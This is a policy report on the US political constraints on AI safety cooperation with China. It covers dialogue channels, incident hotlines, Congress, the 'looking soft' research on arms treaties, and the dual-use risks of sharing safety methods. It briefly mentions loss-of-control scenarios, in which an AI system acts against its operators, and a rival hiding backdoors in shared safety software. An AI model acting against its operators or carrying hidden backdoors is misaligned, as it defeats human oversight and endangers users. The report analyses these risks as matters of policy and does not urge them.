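# Domestic political constraints on AI safety cooperation with China

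## What would AI safety cooperation with China involve, and who can block it?

AI safety cooperation means any joint or reciprocal step by governments to reduce dangers from artificial intelligence, from talks to limits that each side can verify. The United States and China have taken few such steps, most of them small. The two countries are competing to build the most capable systems, and an American president who works with Beijing on safety risks being called soft on a rival. Some people think fear of that criticism has kept both countries from taking precautions they badly need. Others think caution about cooperating is right, because a government that shares what it knows about AI may give away part of its lead.

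### Why anyone wants it

American and Chinese companies make most frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The two countries together account for most of the progress in the field, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). A safety arrangement that excluded either country would fail to cover much of frontier AI development.

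Several of the dangers also cross borders. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and would not be released to the public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the announcement the turning point in the movement to restart talks between the two governments. Much of the world runs on the same software, so a criminal group with such a model could attack targets in either country. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the purpose of the talks in May 2026 was to keep powerful models away from such groups.

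Accidents are a separate worry. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose views appear in the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, warned that a government could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. Another worry is loss of control, where a system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Yaqi Li points out in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) that a faulty system built in San Francisco endangers users in Shanghai, and vice versa.

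On paper, the two countries worry about similar risks. Siddiqui and colleagues coded 44 policy and company documents from both sides and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and President Biden's executive order on AI, one of the main American texts, is no longer in force. Official documents also show only what a government is willing to write down, not what it would give up.

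A shared danger does not settle the argument for cooperation either. In November 2026 Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On this view, China is a source of the danger, and staying ahead protects Americans better than any exchange could. Bessent also leads the American side of the talks, so one official can evidently support both talks and keeping the lead.

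### From talks to verified limits

Talks are the least demanding form of cooperation. In September 2026 Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue of the second Trump administration, which Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. At this level, the governments exchange views on which risks they take seriously and what they mean by their terms. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) forecast that the two sides might use a first meeting to try to agree on what a frontier model is. Even talks can go wrong. For an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent mainly technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the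 discussion drifting into politics and trade.

An alert channel goes further because it carries facts about a particular event. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set one up in September 2026. *Nou acord între SUA și China pentru inteligența artificială* (Ion, 2026) reports that Bessent had proposed a way for each side to notify the other of events that touched on national security. A useful message would describe what had happened, what it affected and whether it was intentional. But according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, neither government explained what counts as an incident or which agency would use the channel when they announced it. That matters because reporting an incident will often mean admitting a failure to a competitor, and a loose definition makes it easy to stay silent.

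Exchanging testing methods is the lowest step of cooperation at which the receiver learns how to do something, so it is also the lowest at which the complaint about giving away an advantage has some technical basis. Bessent said on November 10, 2026 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These could include test protocols, techniques for red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and ways of keeping a model inside a safe environment.

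Parallel domestic rules need less contact than their place on the ladder suggests. Each government regulates its own companies for its own reasons, and the two need to exchange only the text of their rules. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that in December 2026 six American companies agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the month. China has proposed export controls on AI tools that can hack and are trained on sensitive data, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). These parallel measures don't match, because the American one concerns checks inside companies and the Chinese one concerns what may leave the country.

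A closer fit is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement. Neither government made its own restraint conditional on the other's.

Joint AI safety standards would have American and Chinese engineers work on the same text. No such standard exists. The nearest example is the Biden administration's exemptions that let American companies deal with Chinese organisations in the bodies that write technical standards, where participants exchange draft specifications and the engineering arguments behind them. Outside government, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have published a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms. Li would like work of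 this kind to reach the official standards bodies, but notes that the American side currently has no channel for getting it there.

The most demanding form of cooperation is verified limits, where each side accepts a restriction and lets the other check its compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let each country inspect the other's sites. For AI, each side would probably need to know where the other's large data centres are, how many advanced chips they hold and what their owners are training on them. The United States and China have no such arrangement for AI.

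The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026, on keeping humans involved in military decisions, sets a limit but includes no verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. Its scope is also unclear, because in a single interview Bessent said it covered "any military decisions" and then that it covered major military actions.

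People who favour cooperation disagree about how ambitious it should be. MacCarthy and Schonander want a steady exchange between technical experts, without bargaining or the goal of a treaty or even shared norms, because they think trust is too low for more. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the talks could define red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The main disagreement is over whether a step should depend on the other side taking it too. Unconditional steps are easy because each country would have reason to take them alone, but they cannot deal with a precaution that neither country will take unless its rival does.

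### Who decides in Washington

The president can start almost any of this cooperation without a vote in Congress. Treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but a dialogue, an alert channel or a joint statement is a political commitment that presidents can make on their own authority. They can also conclude executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without going to the Senate as treaties. The Case-Zablocki Act requires the executive branch to send Congress the text of these agreements and, since 2023, of some important non-binding ones, which makes congressional scrutiny harder to avoid than a vote. Actions a president takes alone can also be reversed by the next president without Congress, as when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025.

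The executive branch might not be able to agree to verified limits on its own. A 1961 arms control statute bars it from committing the United States to militarily significant limits on U.S. armaments except by treaty or with further legislation from Congress. It is unclear whether a cap on training AI models would count as such a limit.

Below the president, several departments can advance or delay cooperation. The Treasury runs the current dialogue, while White House and State Department officials led the American team in Geneva. The Commerce Department administers export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing models. The departments sometimes disagree. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Treasury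 Secretary Scott Bessent has been more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Export controls can also apply to models. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its two most capable models, and a similar order could stop any exchange that required Chinese testers to use an American system.

Congress has no formal say over most AI talks, but it can make them difficult in several ways. It can pass laws, and some members are seeking tough new limits on what companies may sell to China and on who may use American technology in data centres abroad. Since 2011 it has used spending bills to bar NASA, the space agency, from most bilateral work with China. Senators can hold up a president's nominees. Committees can call officials and executives to testify in public, as one did in December 2026 with Jensen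 Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, over the smuggling of chips to China. Members can also write letters, which have no legal force, to put accusations on the record and usually to demand an answer.

Companies can also block cooperation, though less visibly, because they hold much of the knowledge worth exchanging. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

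### The political cost, and what it is not

The political risk of a step toward cooperation is what a leader expects to lose at home by taking it, such as votes, support in Congress or standing in the party. One way to lose these is to look soft, which happens when opponents portray dealing with a rival as weakness and enough people believe them. The definition is based on what the leader expects because a president who wrongly fears a backlash will hold back just as much as one who is right.

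Two other reasons for refusing are easy to confuse with this one. An official may think a step is unsafe, for instance because anyone who reads a test for dangerous abilities also learns how to produce them. Or an official may distrust Beijing, expecting it to hide its own incidents while collecting reports of American ones. A rough way to separate the motives is to ask what would change the official's mind. Secrecy would remove most of the political risk, since nobody at home would know, but it would not reassure an official who thinks the step is dangerous. Better verification could resolve distrust and still leave the president open to attack for dealing with China at all.

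In practice, political and security motives for opposing cooperation are mixed. Triolo describes the political cost of letting Chinese institutions use the best American models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software as "politically radioactive". But someone with no election to fight could also oppose the idea, because the same models can find weaknesses to attack, and Beijing might promise to use them only for repair and then use them for attack. In September 2026, Trump explained not sharing AI advances with China by saying that the United States was far ahead. The remark alone does not show whether he was making a judgement about advantage, appealing to voters, or both.

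People can take a hard line on China without opposing safety talks. McGuire wants tighter export controls, but says that even escalating them would not rule out cooperation with China on AI safety.

### Official contacts on AI, 2023 to November 2026

- **November 2023:** Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain.
- **March 2024:** China co-sponsors a US-led resolution on safe AI at the United Nations General Assembly.
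- **May 2024:** Officials meet in Geneva for government talks on AI.
- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to open a government dialogue on AI.
- **September 2026:** Bessent and He Lifeng lead the first round of that dialogue, in the United States.
- **September 25, 2026:** At the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announces a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.
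- **November 19, 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. Bessent says afterwards that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and Trump announces plans for "joint guardrails".
- **November 27, 2026:** The date that the two governments set for the next round of the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

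## Why would looking soft on a rival cost a leader anything?

A president can open AI talks with China without a vote in Congress, so it isn't obvious why the reaction at home should matter. The main explanation in political science is that voters and most legislators cannot tell for themselves whether a rival will keep its word. They know the president has better intelligence, so they judge a deal partly by who is proposing it. They put less trust in a deal proposed by a leader who seems keen on deals in general.

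The evidence on this question comes from nuclear arms treaties and from survey experiments about military rivals, so it applies to AI only by analogy. In this research, a hawk is a politician known for favouring pressure or force against rivals, and a dove is one known for favouring diplomacy.

### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described a national leader as playing at two tables at once, with the foreign leader at one and legislators, party figures, government agencies and interest groups at the other. A move that makes sense at one table may be foolish at the other, and a leader who neglects the domestic table can lose office.

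In Putnam's model, negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then each side's constituents accept or reject it. A side's "win-set" is all the agreements that would win enough support at home, and a deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap. Suppose China wants its inspectors to visit American data centres and will not sign for fewer than 20 visits a year. If Congress would accept up to 40, any number from 20 to 40 could work. If critics in Congress lower that limit to 25, American negotiators can truthfully say they cannot go higher, and they get a better deal. If the critics lower it to 15, no deal is possible.

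Opposition at home can therefore help a negotiator up to a point. Jimmy Carter's administration used it in talks with Panama in the 1970s, warning that any new canal treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. But domestic opposition also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, where a leader means to keep a promise but cannot get it approved. A foreign government that expects this has less reason to negotiate.

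In this theory, "ratification" covers any approval that a deal needs in practice, including informal acceptance by agencies or the public. Putnam's example is the American attempt to trade arms to Iran for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted the deal, but it collapsed as soon as it became public, without a vote in any legislature.

People also compare a deal with having no deal, and the less they think they would lose without one, the harder they are to satisfy. Putnam expected this to make large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States difficult partners. The same reasoning probably applies to AI, given Bessent's view that the American lead is the best defence.

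Fear of looking soft matters most when everyone at home wants the same thing from the rival and disagrees only about how hard to push. Putnam put the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s in this group, because a negotiator is unlikely to be criticized at home for a treaty that cuts the other side's missiles too deeply. Toughness is therefore the safe choice. In other negotiations, some people at home want what the other side is demanding. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, Carter promised to free domestic oil prices and West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus. Each policy already had minority support within the government that promised it, and the summit gave those minorities enough weight to win. AI may partly resemble this second group, since some American officials want stricter testing of models whatever China does.

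### The Nixon-to-China argument

Richard Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist before he flew to Beijing in 1972 and began repairing relations with the Chinese government. The Nixon-to-China argument, a generalisation from his trip, is that hawks lose less political support at home than doves do when they make peace with a rival.

Goldfien (2025) sets out the standard reasoning in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, which is that voters cannot tell whether a dove proposes cooperation because conditions are right or would have proposed it anyway. A hawk already dislikes cooperation, so a hawk who proposes it must have found a good reason. Making peace also helps a hawk electorally by moving them toward the political centre, while doves have a reason to sound tougher than they are so that opponents cannot call them weak.

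Jimmy Carter took office hoping to cooperate with the Soviet Union but came to fear being called "soft on communism". Approval of his Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, while approval of Ronald Reagan's rose sharply once Reagan, a lifelong anti-communist, began to deal seriously with Moscow. Mao Zedong recognized this pattern too, telling Nixon that he preferred rightists because they could do what the left only talked about.

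One problem with this argument is that voters would eventually stop believing the labels if hawks regularly made peace and doves regularly talked tough. A strict version of the argument also cannot explain why doves sign agreements with rivals.

### The ratification premium

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) addresses this problem by arguing that a dovish president can make a deal with a rival but must offer extra concessions at home to get it approved. These extra concessions are the ratification premium. On this view, Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon beat in 1968, could also have gone to China, but he would have had to concede more at home.

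Their model has three people. The president negotiates a treaty in which both countries cut their military effort. The pivotal legislator casts the deciding vote. For a treaty, this is the senator who completes the two-thirds majority. The endorser is a well-informed legislator, such as a defence specialist, whose support colleagues take as a sign that an agreement is safe.

The rival will either carry out its side of the deal (the good state) or cheat (the bad state). The president and the endorser know which, but the pivotal legislator can only guess. The president proposes a treaty, the endorser backs it or stays silent, and then the pivotal legislator votes.

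Each person judges the result by the same formula:

$$\text{payoff} = (1 - m) + g \times \frac{m}{m + r}$$

Here *m* is the share of national resources that goes to the military, and *r* is the same share for the rival. The first part, 1 − *m*, is what remains for everything else. The second part is the country's share of an international prize, such as influence, and that share depends on the country's strength relative to the rival's. *g* is how much a person values the prize, so hawks have a high *g* and doves have a low one.

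Suppose both countries start at 0.25 and the deal would cut both to 0.15. A rival that cheats stays at 0.25.

| | No deal | Deal, and the rival complies | Deal, and the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (*g* = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Hawk (*g* = 1) | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.225 |

If the rival complies, the balance of power stays the same and both sides save money, so a hawk and a dove would each gain 0.10. If the rival cheats, the country still saves 0.10, but its share of the prize falls from a half to three-eighths. The dove values that loss at 0.08, so its total payoff rises from 1.07 to 1.09, while the hawk values it at 0.125, so its payoff falls from 1.25 to 1.225. This dove would choose to spend 0.15 against a rival spending 0.25 with or without a treaty.

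The dove would therefore recommend the deal whether or not the rival was going to comply, while the hawk would recommend it only if the rival was going to comply. So only the hawk's recommendation gives the pivotal legislator evidence that the deal is safe. This holds even if the dove is neither lying nor naive, because the deal is better by the dove's own standards either way.

This argument has a limit. With the same numbers and no endorser to consult, a legislator as hawkish as *g* = 1 gains 0.10 if the rival complies and loses 0.025 if it cheats, and so should accept the dove's deal unless the chance of compliance looks worse than one in five. Distrust of a dove is decisive only when people are already very pessimistic about the rival, or when cheating would do much more damage than it does here.

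In the model, the premium applies only to presidents dovish enough to want the cuts even if the rival cheats, and they need a hawk to vouch for them. A moderate would never sign a deal that the rival was going to break, so a moderate's signature is enough to reassure Congress, and an extreme hawk would not sign any deal.

A hawk can demand concessions in return for supporting an arms treaty. Defence specialists in Congress tend to want smaller arms cuts than their colleagues do, and a specialist from the other party may want the president to fail. To win their support, the president usually offers more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover.

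In the model, even a bought endorsement is informative, because the payment needed to secure it depends on whether the rival will cheat. Suppose the hawkish endorser would gain 0.12 politically from defeating the president. If the rival is honest, the deal itself is worth 0.10 to the endorser, so a payment of 0.02 closes the gap. If the rival will cheat, the deal leaves the endorser 0.025 worse off, so the payment has to reach 0.145. Colleagues can therefore infer from a small payment that the deal is safe, provided they can see the payment. Kreps et al. assume they can, and their cases largely support this assumption.

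Polarisation makes it harder for a president to win Senate support. In the model, a partisan wish to see the president fail has the same effect as sincere hawkishness, and an observer usually cannot tell the two apart. As the parties move apart, the deciding senator sees more Democratic presidents as doves, and those presidents must offer that senator larger concessions. They also have more reason to use executive agreements instead of treaties.

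### What Carter offered and Obama paid

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of nuclear agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

Nixon signed the first strategic arms limitation agreements, SALT I, in 1972. Democrats controlled the Senate, but it approved both by 88 votes to 2. The military chiefs wanted new weapons in return for their support, and Nixon agreed to fund the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. But Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said the chiefs had asked for what the administration was "determined to do anyway." Henry Jackson, the Senate's leading hawk, settled for a promise that the next agreement would set equal limits.

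Carter signed that next agreement, SALT II, in June 1979. By then he had cancelled the B-1 and called for the elimination of all nuclear weapons, and critics saw him as weak on defence. He looked for a hawk to vouch for the treaty. Jackson compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted to run for president and opposed the treaty. That left Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia whom other senators trusted on military matters.

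In return for supporting the treaty, Nunn and two colleagues asked for real growth in defence spending of at least 4 to 5 percent a year, when Carter had requested 3 percent. Carter resisted for months, partly because of inflation and partly because senators on the left objected to buying new arms in order to pass an arms treaty. On December 12, 1979, he announced an increase of around 4 percent. Nunn wanted more but was reportedly leaning toward supporting the treaty. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to stop considering it. In the model's terms, the invasion convinced senators that the world was in its bad state, and no concession Carter could reasonably offer would change their minds.

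The second pair of treaties is closer in content. George W. Bush's 2002 agreement with Russia, SORT, limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. It had no inspection system of its own. Senator John Kerry called it flimsy, but the Senate approved it 95–0. Barack Obama's New START, signed in 2010, set a limit of 1,550 and included a new inspection system. Obama also expected the Senate to approve his treaty easily.

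Obama first promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal, which he said was more than he would have preferred. He hoped to win over Jon Kyl, a Republican senator who had long opposed arms control and whom Republican colleagues trusted to negotiate for them. Administration officials contacted Kyl at least 30 times. After Republicans gained seats in the November 2010 elections, Obama raised the offer to about $85 billion over ten years, but Kyl still refused. Another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed the treaty instead, with the promised spending unchanged, and it passed 71–26. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, said that Bush could have told senators to trust him, but that they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal available.

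These cases fit the theory well, but other things changed between the treaties. SALT II was broader than SALT I, and a series of crises soured relations with Moscow while the Senate was debating it. Before New START, Russia had invaded Georgia, the old inspection system had expired, and Democrats and Republicans had grown further apart. Nunn is also an imperfect match for the hawkish endorser in the model, since his voting record puts him slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. Democratic presidents plainly gave up more for Senate support, but two pairs of treaties are too few to tell how much of the difference came from their reputation as doves.

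A president can also be unable to meet senators' demands for ratifying a treaty. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Bill Clinton had signed. Only 7 percent of the Republicans who voted supported it. Still, Democratic and Republican presidents have won ratification of major arms control treaties at about the same rate since 1945.

Voters played little part in this history. Shortly before the vote on New START, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. Obama paid the $85 billion to satisfy senators. A president might suffer serious political damage for dealing with a rival even when the public supports it or isn't paying attention.

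### The hawk's advantage in experiments

A survey experiment can vary a president's reputation while holding everything else constant, which is impossible with the treaty cases. Mattes and Weeks (2019) used this method in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* because earlier evidence on the hawk's advantage was mixed. They chose China as the rival, so their results are more relevant to AI cooperation with China than most of this research.

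In a study by Mattes and Weeks (2018), 1,200 Americans read about a fictional president in 2027, when relations with China are very tense and the Arctic is a flash point. Some read that the president was known as a hawk, and others that he was known as a dove. The president then either kept the existing policy or made a conciliatory gesture by removing troops and cancelling military exercises in the Arctic.

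The gesture to China was unpopular whether a hawk or a dove made it. Compared with doing nothing, it raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for the dove and 12 points for the hawk, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. When respondents were then told that China had taken advantage of the gesture, they punished both kinds of president, but the dove more. When they were told that China had responded in a friendly way, the hawk's approval rose, while the dove still lost support.

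Answers to the follow-up questions supported both mechanisms in the theory. People were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they were more likely to see that hawk as a moderate.

The 23-point figure is not a reliable estimate for AI. Respondents judged a troop withdrawal, which is a bigger and more visible concession than a meeting about how to test models, so the penalty for AI talks could be much smaller. It could also be larger, because the experiment did not include attack advertisements. Leaders' real reputations are also less clear than a label in a survey. In 2018, Mattes and Weeks thought Donald Trump's hawkishness could help him sell talks with North Korea at home, but other scholars writing at the time doubted it.

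### Trusted at home, doubted abroad

A deal also needs the rival's agreement, and a hawkish reputation may make that harder to get. The same researchers ran two further experiments in 2021, with 2,389 American adults in April and 2,186 in May. This time the respondents were the foreign audience. They read that a Russian president, either a hawk or a dove, had closed some of Russia's military bases in the Arctic, then said whether the United States should close some of its own.

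In the May experiment, the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic. When a Russian hawk closed one of seven bases, about 30 percent of respondents wanted to reciprocate. When a dove did the same, support was 16 points higher, and respondents were 31 points more likely to believe that the leader wanted peace. A friendly act is out of character for a hawk. That helps hawks at home, where voters take it as a sign of good judgement, but it makes foreigners suspect a trick.

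The dove's advantage depended on the balance of power. In the April experiment, Russia was stronger in the Arctic and would have remained so after closing one of its nine bases. Only about 17 percent of respondents wanted to reciprocate a hawk's gesture, and a dove's reputation added less than three points, which was not statistically significant. When Russia closed seven of the nine bases, overall support for reciprocating rose from 18 to 44 percent, and the dove had a statistically significant advantage of six points. People who feel their country is behind seem to care more about the size of a concession than about who makes it.

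Larger gestures did not make up for a hawk's reputation, although the researchers had expected them to. In the May experiment, the dove's advantage was 16 points for closing one of seven bases and 12 points for closing five, a difference that could easily be chance.

All the respondents were American, so their answers don't show whether Chinese officials or citizens would react to an American hawk in the same way. Goldfien suggests that leaders may see a hawk differently from the public, because a foreign leader gains little from a sincere partner who cannot get a deal approved. Mikhail Gorbachev wrote after Reagan's death that Reagan's most important quality was having the trust of the American people. Goldfien concludes that the most promising pairing is a hawk who has to face elections and a dove who doesn't. The evidence comes from two detailed cases, the end of the Cold War and the peace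 between Egypt and Israel. Both ended in success, so they cannot show how often the same pairing fails.

### Audience costs are a different penalty

Political scientists also write about audience costs, which are easy to confuse with the penalty for looking soft. An audience cost is the penalty a leader faces at home for breaking their word by backing down from a public threat or commitment.

In *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, Tomz (2009) surveyed 1,127 American adults to measure public disapproval of empty threats. They read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and 33 percent disapproved. In the other the president threatened to act and then did nothing, and 49 percent disapproved. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so the extra 16 points came from the empty threat.

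Politicians seem to expect this reaction. Tomz's team gave a similar story to a small sample of 47 British members of Parliament. Of the 27 who read about a prime minister who made an empty threat, 59 percent thought most voters would disapprove, compared with 15 percent of the 20 who read about one who stayed out.

The 16 points may mix two reactions. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) argues that people punish leaders both for being inconsistent and for threatening force in the first place. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) found that presidents lose more approval for abandoning a specific threat than a vague one.

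In Mattes and Weeks's experiment, the president had promised nothing about the Arctic, so the disapproval of the gesture was a punishment for being dovish, not an audience cost. The two penalties can also have opposite effects. A president who had publicly vowed never to discuss AI testing with China would face an audience cost for starting. But a president who had publicly committed to an alert channel might face one for abandoning it, and fear of that cost would protect cooperation.

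Hawks may lose some of the benefit of a tough reputation if they make a deal with China that they had specifically ruled out, because they would be breaking a promise. A hawk who has only been tough on China in general would not face this problem. None of these studies tested the combination of a hawkish reputation and a broken promise, so this is only a plausible inference.

Trager and Vavreck also found that when Republicans in Congress back a Democratic president who chooses a peaceful option, the president's approval rises. Endorsement from the side that voters expect to object seems to persuade the public as well as other senators.

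Tomz explains that the historical record is a poor guide to audience costs because leaders avoid behaviour they expect to be punished for, so few punishments take place. The same must be true of the cost of looking soft. If presidents reject every deal that would hurt them politically, there will be very few recorded cases of that harm.

### Where AI differs from arms control

The ratification premium comes from treaties about weapons that each side could count. Senators still argued about verification, but a missile silo is a physical object in a known place. AI models are software, and a developer can copy them or train new ones without any outward sign. In the endorsement model, the president and the endorser both know whether the rival will comply. With AI, perhaps neither does. A hawk's endorsement would then show willingness to take the risk, which is less informative to colleagues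 than an informed judgement that the deal was safe.

Most AI agreements don't go to a ratification vote, so a senator like Nunn or Kyl has no vote to trade for concessions, and the premium should be lower. Ratification in Putnam's broad sense can still fail if agencies delay or Congress cuts off money. Without a vote, the president also doesn't get senators' names on the agreement, which makes it easier for opponents to attack. Avoiding a vote may itself be a sign of a large premium, since Kreps and colleagues expect presidents who face one to look for ways around the Senate.

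They also warn that their argument may not apply as well to issues with a lot of money at stake. Few interest groups lobby on arms control, and those that do tend to be ideological. On trade, many more groups want something in return for their support, and they give Congress its own information, which weakens the president's advantage. AI looks more like trade in this respect, because chipmakers and AI companies have large sales and investments that depend on policy toward China. It is also less clear what a president could offer the hawks in place of new missiles, though tighter export controls are one candidate.

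In the arms control model, a deal is safe as long as the rival keeps its word, and a trusted hawk can reassure people that it will. An exchange of AI testing methods differs most in that it could be unsafe even if China honoured every term.

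## When does sharing safety information give away an advantage?

Critics who accuse a president of surrendering an advantage to China may be playing politics, but they may also be right. Their argument has three premises:

1. Safety knowledge is often dual-use, meaning that it helps make a system safer and also helps make it more capable or more dangerous.
2. China can use what it learns and hide what it does.
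3. Falling behind China would hurt Americans more than the risks that sharing reduces.

If an exchange meets all three conditions, the United States loses by taking part. Sharing some methods of testing for dangerous abilities probably meets them, but most of what the two governments have agreed to so far does not.

### The sceptics' case

David Sacks was the White House's AI "czar" until May 2026 and still co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. In September 2026 he said that China had already rejected slowing down, and that the United States could not check Chinese promises about AI the way it had checked Soviet promises about nuclear weapons. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

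The American lead may also be short. In June 2026 Sacks put it at "only six to nine months", as reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. If he is right, a method that saved Chinese developers one month would cut the lead by 11 to 17 percent. The loss would also be permanent, because Washington could not take back a method it had shared, even if it ended the dialogue.

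The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers to a huge number of questions. China responded by accusing the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", but that complaint is about American motives and doesn't settle whether the copying took place. A sceptic can reasonably expect that anyone who takes capabilities Americans try to protect will also make full use of any safety information Americans share.

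Some people also see the US lead as a safety measure, because a country in second place cannot easily slow down for more testing. Anthropic's public position fits this view. The company says the United States must protect its lead, and in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development while urging Washington to slow China's progress by keeping US chip restrictions. But Amodei added that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China.

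The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a model of how much room a lead provides. The country that is behind advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* each month. If the leader stops, the time the follower needs to catch up is:

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

The follower slows down as it catches up, because it has less left to learn from the leader. A leader that is six months ahead might therefore be able to stop for 12 months before losing first place. That would require about 80 percent of the follower's progress before the stop to come from the leader. In a fuller version of the model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader gives the leader almost three more months.

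This supports the sceptics, because it means leaks use up the time a leader could spend on safety. But Gan took the 6 and 12 months from a scenario, so the 80 percent is not a measurement. The figure also covers every route by which knowledge reaches the follower, and an official exchange of safety methods would probably be a small part of the total.

Sacks does not oppose all contact with China. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, he said the two countries might agree on cyber standards, since neither wants "rogue actors" to use AI for dangerous purposes, but he expected the results to be "a little bit limited" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*).

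### Which safety knowledge is dual-use?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-known example of a safety method that also makes a model more useful. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer, which makes harmful answers less common. By contrast, a method for proving how much computing power a company used to train a model does not improve the model.

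*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four ways that joint safety research can go wrong. It can make AI systems everywhere more capable, including at things no government wants them to do. It can help the rival catch up. It can expose secrets outside AI, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. And it can give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

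They then applied these risks to four areas of research:

| Area | What could go wrong | How to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | The rival learns about chips or data-centre security, or hides a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Check only claims about facts that both sides already know, and develop the tools in public |
| Shared protocols | The rival steers a standard to favour its own companies | Write down existing knowledge, and specify outcomes instead of methods |
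| Shared infrastructure | The rival uses the computing power or software to build stronger models | Share general testing software and keep details of national systems private |
| Evaluation methods | The rival learns how to get the best performance out of a model | Work on less sensitive abilities and on making tests more reliable |

Bucknall and colleagues judged that cooperating on verification research and protocols would be easier than cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations. They ranked the areas by reasoning about each one rather than by counting past leaks, and they did not try to compare the benefits. Sensitivity can also vary more within an area than between areas. For example, tests for biased answers are much less sensitive than tests of whether a model can attack a power grid, although both are evaluations.

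A lot of safety knowledge is already public, so an official exchange could give away less. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of these papers have no foreign co-author. Useful knowledge has also come from China. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a way of building neural networks with many more layers, which advanced the whole field. Supporters of cooperation could cite this history, but so could sceptics, because Bucknall and colleagues also note that American joint ventures gave China's technology industry a significant boost.

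### A technique that makes a model 25 percent safer

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests a test for deciding what to share. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

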